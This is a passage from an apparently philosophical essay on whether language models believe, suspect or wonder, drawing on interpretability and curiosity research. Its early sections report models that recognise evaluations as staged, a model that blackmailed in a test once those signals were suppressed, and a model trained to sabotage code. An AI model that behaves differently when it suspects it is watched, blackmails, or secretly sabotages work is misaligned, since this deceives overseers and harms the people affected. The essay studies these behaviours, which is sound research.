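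In another experiment, researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So its answers suggest that it believed the passage was in French, while its continuation suggests that it didn't. A representationalist could say that the belief is whatever the model uses in its reasoning, and that continuing a text is a skill that doesn't depend on this belief. A dispositionalist has more reason to say that the model only partly believes the passage is in French.

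### Why a list of words is not a thought log

Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The word "fake" is similarly ambiguous when it appears in the Jacobian lens's output. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), "fake" and "fictional" appeared while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails in the blackmail test. "Fake" also appeared when Claude read search results that someone had written to manipulate it. It appeared again, along with "secretly" and "deliberately", when a model trained to sabotage code began its reply to an ordinary request.

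For the emails and the search results, the natural interpretation is that the model judged them to be fake. For the sabotaged code, "fake" seems to be part of what the model intends to do. The word alone doesn't show what is fake, or whether the model believes it, intends it or is only considering it. The lens also shows words for things the model is thinking about only because it was asked to. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared, but this doesn't mean Claude believed anything about oranges.

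A more accurate lens would not solve this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in a text contribute very noisy rates, which distort the average. Their version of the lens mostly discards these and more reliably finds the middle steps in a model's reasoning, but it still produces a list of words. To get propositions, one would have to work out which words belong together, as Feng and colleagues did for names and countries.

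Anthropic turned off the patterns for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words, and ran the blackmail test again. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the unaltered test, but with the patterns off it sometimes did. The patterns therefore seem to affect what the model does, which is a good reason to take them more seriously than if they were merely associated with tests. But they need not amount to a belief that the emails are staged, since a suspicion could have the same effect. A person who thinks there is a 30% chance that a shop has a hidden camera may also decide not to steal.

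### Belief, middling credence or wondering

The sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario" expresses a proposition, which a list of words does not, but it doesn't show which attitude the model has to that proposition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use several terms for what they find. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, they write that the model "knows" that even numbers earn a reward and "suspects" that it may be in a test. Elsewhere they refer to its credence that it is in one.

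The wording of an explanation is a poor guide to the attitude of the model under study. The verbaliser learned to write from summaries whose prompt encouraged hedging, so the hesitancy of a phrase like "feels like" may come from the summaries and not from the model. It is better to consider what each attitude would lead the model to do.

| Possible entry in a thought log | What one would expect |
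|---|---|
| Believes that this is a test | It behaves much as it does after someone tells it that it is in a test |
| Has a credence of 0.5 that this is a test | Its choices depend on how bad it would be to be wrong |
| Wonders whether this is a test | It takes an opportunity to find out, and either answer ends the matter |
| Merely has tests in mind | Whether this is a test makes no difference to its choices |

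One could distinguish belief from a middling credence by varying the stakes. Suppose that a model in charge of a company's email reads that someone will erase the backups at midnight, and let p be its credence that the message is staged. If warning an engineer does 1 unit of harm when the message is staged and prevents 9 when it is real, a warning is worthwhile if 9(1 − p) > p, or p < 0.9. If a warning prevented only 1 unit, p would have to be below 0.5. A model with a credence of 0.6 should therefore send the warning in the first case but not in the second, while a model that is sure the message is staged should not send it in either.

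This experiment has the advantage of not asking the model about tests, since a direct question might lead it to a conclusion it had not drawn before, and it might not answer honestly. The main difficulty is that the calculation assumes the model cares about the backups. If it wants to impress whoever is grading it, it may send the warning even when it is certain the message is staged.

As a scenario becomes more obviously artificial, a model's credence that it is a test should keep rising, but wondering should become more common at first and then disappear, because a model that is certain no longer wonders. The existing measurements could not have revealed this pattern. The grader only decided whether each explanation indicated awareness of a test, so it did not distinguish concluding that the scenario was a test from wondering whether it was.

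In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss a finding that when the evidence is ambiguous, early layers represent the ambiguity, but the patterns the lens finds in later layers quickly settle on one possibility. If suspicion of a test works the same way, a model with a credence of 0.6 and one with a credence of 0.95 might both have "fictional" at the top of the list. The lens would then be better at identifying which possibility the model had settled on than at measuring how sure it was. Dehaene and Naccache recommend testing whether these patterns also encode the model's confidence and the boundary between what it knows and what it does not, though finding such a boundary would not be enough to show that the model wonders.

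The evidence so far supports the claim that models sometimes represent a situation as staged without saying so in their text, and that this affects what they do. Either a belief that the situation is staged or moderate confidence that it is would explain these results, and nothing in the experiments points specifically to wondering.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic worked on both methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey warned that developers may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes, because the model may do more of its thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

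## Models that ask questions: what would show that a system wonders

The questions that models ask are a more obvious place to look for wondering than the experiments on suspected tests, which did not measure it. Assistants ask their users many questions, such as "What do you mean by that?" and "Would you like me to continue?" People often ask questions because they wonder, but they also ask to be polite or to keep a conversation going, and a model's questions could have equally varied causes.

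### What makes a question curious

*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, October 2026) sorted the questions that assistants had asked in four public collections of conversations: WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT and OASST1. It classed six kinds of question as curiosity-oriented and four as ordinary.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Curious: missing information | "What problem does it solve?" |
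| Curious: causes | "Why did this happen?" |
| Curious: other possibilities | "What else might explain this?" |
| Curious: reflection | "What assumptions are you making?" |
| Curious: other people's views | "How might they interpret this?" |
| Curious: hypothetical changes | "What if the context changed?" |
| Ordinary: context for the task | "What topic should this be about?" |
| Ordinary: clarification | "What do you mean by X?" |
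| Ordinary: managing the task | "What format should I use?" |
| Ordinary: keeping the conversation going | "Would you like me to continue?" |

Separate categories covered questions that pry into private matters or push the user towards an answer. A language model discarded questions that were not addressed to the user, such as dialogue in a story, and sorted the rest. Human annotators agreed with the model about whether a question counted as curious in 92% of a sample.

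The study reports that 17% to 28% of the questions were curious, but its counts imply a higher share. The percentages for each dataset are based on all the candidate questions, including those the sorting model discarded. Among questions that assistants actually asked users, the share ranges from 21% in LMSYS-Chat-1M to 39% in WildChat. The models in these conversations are old, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the most inquisitive.

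To study how curious questions affect users, Borah and colleagues paired each one with an ordinary question from the same family of models on the same broad topic. Users' next messages showed curiosity more often after the curious question, by 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points in three of the datasets but only 1.5 points in OASST1. These are correlations, and they may not be robust. In a separate sample that followed users for five turns, users showed slightly less curiosity over the first three turns if the assistant had asked a curious question. The researchers also showed 50 people various replies to the same message. They most often preferred a direct answer, but were more likely to say that a curious question would keep them thinking.

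Borah and colleagues use "model curiosity" for observable behaviour and attribute no psychological state to the models. They are right to be cautious, because their categories depend on what a question invites the user to do. A tutor can ask "What assumptions are you making?" without caring about the answer. They class "What do you mean by X?" as ordinary, yet an assistant that can't continue without the answer has an obvious use for it. If an assistant ever wonders what a user means, we would expect it to ask this. Eli's question about his platform is just as practical, and might not count as curious either.

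People wrote the assistant's side of the conversations in OASST1, and about 28% of their questions counted as curious, which is within the range for language models. We therefore can't tell from the share of curious questions whether the asker is a person, let alone whether it wonders.

### Training a model to ask

Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, compared models' questions with those that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. They had six models write questions on 16 topics as if they came from each country. The models' questions varied much less than people's did in features such as ambiguity and open-endedness, with a standard deviation of 0.029 against 0.079, and were closest to the questions people asked in Western countries. This part of the study measures how well models imitate people's questions, which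 a model could do well or badly without wondering about anything.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on questions from Yahoo! Answers and Reddit. They gave it 70 statements that invite a follow-up, such as "A guest walked straight into the kitchen at someone's house." The prompt called the model a curious agent but didn't tell it to ask anything. A version with a small set of added weights asked a question 75% of the time, and a version with all its weights retrained did so 20% of the time. The original model never asked one. It replied to a statement about Brazilian football by writing that it was "intrigued" and describing the fans' chanting.

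So a model can claim to be curious without asking anything, and a modest amount of training can make it ask questions. The test lasted only one round of conversation, so it didn't show what the model would have done with an answer. The model may have learned only that questions tend to follow statements.

Some tests require models to pretend not to know things. In *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a2+b2=c2?*, Javaji and Zhu gave models 1,988 statements, many from physics and chemistry, and prompted them to ask what a curious person would ask on first seeing each one. A language model has probably seen Pythagoras' theorem thousands of times and could answer many of its own questions about it.

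### Giving models a curiosity questionnaire

Psychologists measure people's curiosity partly by asking them about it. In *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave nine models a standard questionnaire with 24 statements, such as "I view challenging situations as an opportunity to grow and learn." The models rated how well each statement described them, from 1 to 7. GPT-4o averaged 6.6 on enjoyment of exploring, compared with 5.0 for people, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the top rating every time. All the models scored lower than people on tolerating the stress of uncertainty.

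People who agree with one statement about a trait usually agree with other statements about it. On a measure of this consistency, people scored above 0.8 for every trait, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.29 and 0.61. The model's ratings therefore may not reflect any stable trait.

The researchers also adapted three behavioural tests. In the first, a model filled in the missing letters of a word and could then give up part of its reward to see the answer. Models did so in 70% to 80% of cases, and people in 37.8%. In the second, the model chose between two windows in an imaginary submarine, one of which offered a wider and less predictable range of fish. Every model chose the unpredictable window less often than people did. In the third, models chatted with a stranger played by GPT-4o, and overall they asked about as many questions as people do.

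Wang and colleagues conclude that models are generally more curious than people, though more cautious in the face of uncertainty. The missing-letter game is weak evidence that they are more curious. A person who gives up part of her reward to see the answer loses something she wants, while the model only reads that its reward will shrink, and we don't know whether it cares. A more informative test would compare words that have only one possible completion with words that have several. A model that wonders what the word is should ask for the answer more often when several words fit.

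Both this study and the one across cultures found that models reason better when they ask themselves questions. On a test of piecing together evidence, Llama 3 8B scored 48.3% after training on ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 58.5% after training on reasoning full of questions. Reasoning this way is closer to wondering as Drucker describes it, since the model goes through possible answers to a question. But the training rewarded right answers in a required format, so asking questions may just be a good way to produce those answers.

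### What a model's own report can show

A model that claims to be curious about black holes might be right, but we need a reason to think its reports track what is going on inside it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers steered a model's activations towards a concept and asked it which concept it was. Models often wrongly answered "apple", which was Llama's most common wrong answer and made up 21.3% of its mistakes. Qwen gives "apple" a very high probability whenever someone asks it for a word, so its answer may reflect that habit more than its activations. A model that claims to be fascinated by black holes may likewise be drawing on what people usually find fascinating.

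Such reports could still become evidence if they predicted something else. Suppose a model picks five questions out of twenty as the ones it is curious about. In separate conversations, it gets a few searches to use as it likes, and it uses them on the same five. Its report would then help predict its behavior, as a strong model's stated probability helps predict its decisions. Without such a connection, the report shows only that the model can describe curiosity and that its training made this description likely.

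### Rewarding an agent for surprise

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn it more reward. The reward usually comes from the task, like the score in a video game. But researchers have also long rewarded agents for encountering things they failed to predict, and they call this a curiosity reward. A standard version, from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, is

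r_t = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t)

Here x_t is what the agent observes at time t, a_t is its action, and x_{t+1} is what it observes next. The function φ condenses an observation into a shorter list of numbers. A separate predictor assigns a probability p to what happens next, and less probable outcomes give larger rewards. With natural logarithms, an outcome with a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The predictor keeps learning, so familiar places gradually stop producing rewards.

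Burda and colleagues trained agents with only this reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. In 75% of the Atari games, their best version outscored an agent that acted at random, although it was not trained on the score. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the agent learned to keep the ball in play. Losing would have returned it to the starting arrangement of bricks, which it had seen many times and could easily predict.

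The reward fails when something stays unpredictable however much the agent learns. One example is a television whose remote control picks one of 100 channels at random. The best possible predictor gives each channel a probability of 0.01, so every press gives a reward of 4.61. A new corridor might also give 4.61 at first, but that reward falls as the predictor learns what is there, so the agent will end up in front of the television. When Burda and colleagues put a television that the agent could control into a maze, the agent learned to get through the maze much more slowly.

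*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the reward and an early remedy to work that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The remedy is to reward the agent when its prediction errors *shrink*. The agent then gets no reward for watching the television, because it never gets better at predicting it, but it is rewarded for exploring the corridor as long as it is still learning. It is hard, though, to estimate how much there is left to learn. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) instead had the agent predict only features of the scene connected with its own actions. This filters out much irrelevant noise, but it fails if the agent has the television's remote control.

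### A question or only a drive

The agent in front of the television seems to have a drive but no question, because nothing it could see there would end its interest. We could say that it wonders what the next picture will be, but it finds out as soon as it presses the button, and then it presses again just as readily. We would have to attribute a new question to it for every press, and this would predict its behaviour no better than saying that it seeks surprise.

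An agent that earns rewards for learning is a better candidate. It stops exploring a corridor once it can predict it as well as possible, so an observer could attribute to it the issue of how the corridor works, as with Carruthers's rat pup in a new maze. But the agent would abandon this issue for any other that offered faster learning, whereas Eli would keep wondering about his platform even if he could learn more from the vending machine.

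Carruthers could accept that such an agent is curious without having a question, provided it has something like an urge to investigate. The reward formula does not guarantee such an urge. The designers use the reward to adjust the network that chooses the actions, but this network need not represent or want the reward. It may head for unfamiliar corridors only because doing so earned reward in training. Researchers could check by letting the agent learn what is in a corridor by some other means. If it still went in, it would be following a habit.

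### Agents that look for information

Curiosity rewards come from work on robots and video games, and researchers disagree about how they apply to language models. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that most current agents built on language models explore randomly rather than curiously. A curious agent, they say, predicts how its environment will respond, improves its predictions from the results, chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn, and keeps what it has learned after the original observations have left its context. They object to calling a reward "curiosity" when it only encourages a model to write answers to which it assigns low probability, which the model can do without learning anything about the world.

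Three recent systems do act on what they expect to learn. WorldLLM (2025) keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them based on what happens, and seeks out events that it predicts badly. SENSEI learns a model of its surroundings and explores where that model is most uncertain. AutoDiscovery has a language model state how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and favours lines of research in which that belief changes a lot. These systems not only register that they lack information but also act to get it. However, their designers built the part that makes them do this, and an ordinary assistant may not have anything similar.

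Wondering does not seem to require that an agent keep what it learns. A person with severe amnesia can wonder where her keys are, look for them, and later forget the whole episode. It matters more that the agent notices the answer when it appears. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by placing complete solutions where agents were likely to come across them.

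| Set of tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (email, notes and calendars) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

In AppWorld, the instructions for the agent's tools described a command that returned the complete solution. One model, gpt-oss-120b, saw this description in 97.5% of its attempts and used the command in 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, longer reasoning raised the rate at which the same model used the solutions it found from 18% to 46%. Much stronger models now exist and may do better.

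Some agents may have left the planted solutions alone because using them looked like cheating, but this can't be the whole explanation. The instructions that made an agent most likely to use a planted solution also gave the best results on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions. It seems more likely that the agents were looking for particular things and ignored the rest. They resemble the station app, which queries one server every ten seconds and, unlike Eli, would carry on after a loudspeaker had announced the platform.

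### When somebody else sets the question

A sceptic could accept that an agent searches flexibly and stops at the right moment, but still object that it is only pursuing the user's question, since an assistant asks nothing when left to itself.

People often work on questions that others have set. A detective doesn't choose which murder to investigate, but she may well wonder who did it. Amayuelas and colleagues similarly count an agent as curious if it investigates an assigned subject. They treat choosing what to investigate as a further achievement that no current system has fully managed.

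Still, someone can be given a question without wondering about it. A clerk who types a query into a database and passes on the result needn't wonder about anything. Unlike the clerk, the detective lets the question guide what she does. She breaks it into smaller questions that nobody gave her, and she notices evidence in places where nobody told her to look. Coding agents also break questions into smaller ones. An agent told to fix a bug may try to find out which function writes a certain file, although the user has never heard of that function. The planted solutions suggest that agents are much worse at noticing evidence where nobody told them to look.

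Wondering doesn't require wanting to know something for its own sake, so an assistant that drops a question when its task is cancelled could have been wondering until then. If Eli decides to take a taxi, he will stop wondering about the platform, but he was wondering about it before. The sceptic could suggest cancelling the task to see whether the agent still wants the answer. It probably won't, whereas some detectives go on thinking about a case for years after it is closed. Haziza would say that only those detectives were curious, because he thinks curiosity does involve wanting to know for its own sake. The objection does establish that assistants show little sign of wondering about anything on their own initiative.

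### A test based on the logic

The logic of wondering suggests a more direct test, although this is an inference and not a reported result. Researchers could try to create two copies of a model that, like Dana and Eli, have the same information but different open questions.

Both copies read in the same notice that a train is late, its platform may have changed and the station café may have closed early. Both have tools for checking the platform and the café. Copy A's task is to find out whether the platform has changed, and copy B's is to find out whether the café is open. Because a task is also information, each copy reads the other's task too. The only information they don't share is which copy each one is. Researchers would first question both about the train, the platform and the café to check that their beliefs and credences match.

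While the copies are searching, both receive a message by an unexpected route, for example in a passenger's complaint about something else. If each copy wonders about its own question, they should react as follows.

| Information in the message | Copy A (platform) | Copy B (café) |
|---|---|---|
| The platform has changed | Stops searching | Continues |
| The platform has not changed | Stops searching | Continues |
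| The café is closed | Continues | Stops searching |
| Staff will announce the platform later | Continues | Continues |

The first two rows matter because either answer resolves a yes-or-no question. A copy that stopped only when it learned that the platform had changed might have been trying to confirm a suspicion. The last row is a check that copy A isn't just reacting to the word "platform".

Next, researchers could train a probe to tell the two copies apart from their activations, but the probe might only detect a record of which task each copy was given. Copy A will still have that record after it has found the answer, just as Eli will remember that he used to wonder about the platform. So the researchers need to find a state that is present while the question is open and disappears when either answer arrives.

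Finally, before either copy starts searching, the researchers would replace this state in copy A with copy B's. Copy A should now check the café, ignore news about the platform and stop when it learns whether the café is open. Its beliefs about the train, the platform and the café should stay the same, so in the logic's terms, the swap should change its inquisitive state but not its information state. If copy A checked the café once and then went back to the platform, the researchers would have transferred a plan for a single action rather than a question.

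### Moving a question into another story

One published experiment comes fairly close to the swap. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) gave language models a short text followed by a request for something in it. In one example, a model reads a story about Bob, who is in Paris, and has to name the main character. The researchers also run the model on a different story that ends with a question about the city. They copy its activations from a middle layer at the last word of this second prompt and insert them at the same place in the first. The model then answers "Paris", which answers the second prompt's question with information from the first prompt's story.

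They tried this with 18 models on 15 tasks, including translation and reading computer code. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the models kept at least 70% of the probability they had given to the right answer. So language models often represent a request separately enough from the text that researchers can move it to another text.

This supports one part of the proposed test, that a question can have its own internal state that directs retrieval. But the answer was already in the story, and the model gave it immediately, so the question never stayed open. The experiment also doesn't show what happens to the state after an answer arrives. In addition, the two stories gave the model different information.

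Other results suggest that the full swap would be difficult. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that activations from the end of an agent's reasoning indicated fairly well how settled it was on its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But replacing these activations with ones from a case where the agent preferred a different action did not reliably change what it did. A failed swap would therefore be weak evidence that a model has no open question, since the researchers might have changed the wrong layer or too little of the state. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that the same intervention could have opposite effects in an empty prompt and in a long conversation, so the researchers should make the swap when the two copies are at the same point in nearly identical conversations.

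A successful swap would not settle whether the model wonders in the full sense, because a simple program could pass the same test. Suppose the station app stores the word "platform" or "café", searches for that word, and deletes it when it receives an answer. Changing the stored word would change what the app searches for and which answer ends the search. The app has an issue-directed state in Chalmers's generalised sense, but few people would say that it wonders.

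Some programs store questions that their users, rather than the programs themselves, have yet to settle. HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex* describes a system that leads a user through a stored network of questions drawn from Mill's *On Liberty*. It tracks whether the user's judgement holds up against further questions, so how far the inquiry has come depends on the user's progress, not on anything the system needs to know.

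An interpretationist would want a model, unlike the station app, to search in ways that no short description of a program predicts. Teague would look for a desire to understand, and Drucker would look for the activity of considering possible answers. Researchers could extend the proposed test to look for that activity by using the Jacobian lens while copy A waits for news. They could check whether particular platform numbers appear and disappear in its activations, and whether those numbers change when copy A learns that one of the platforms is closed.
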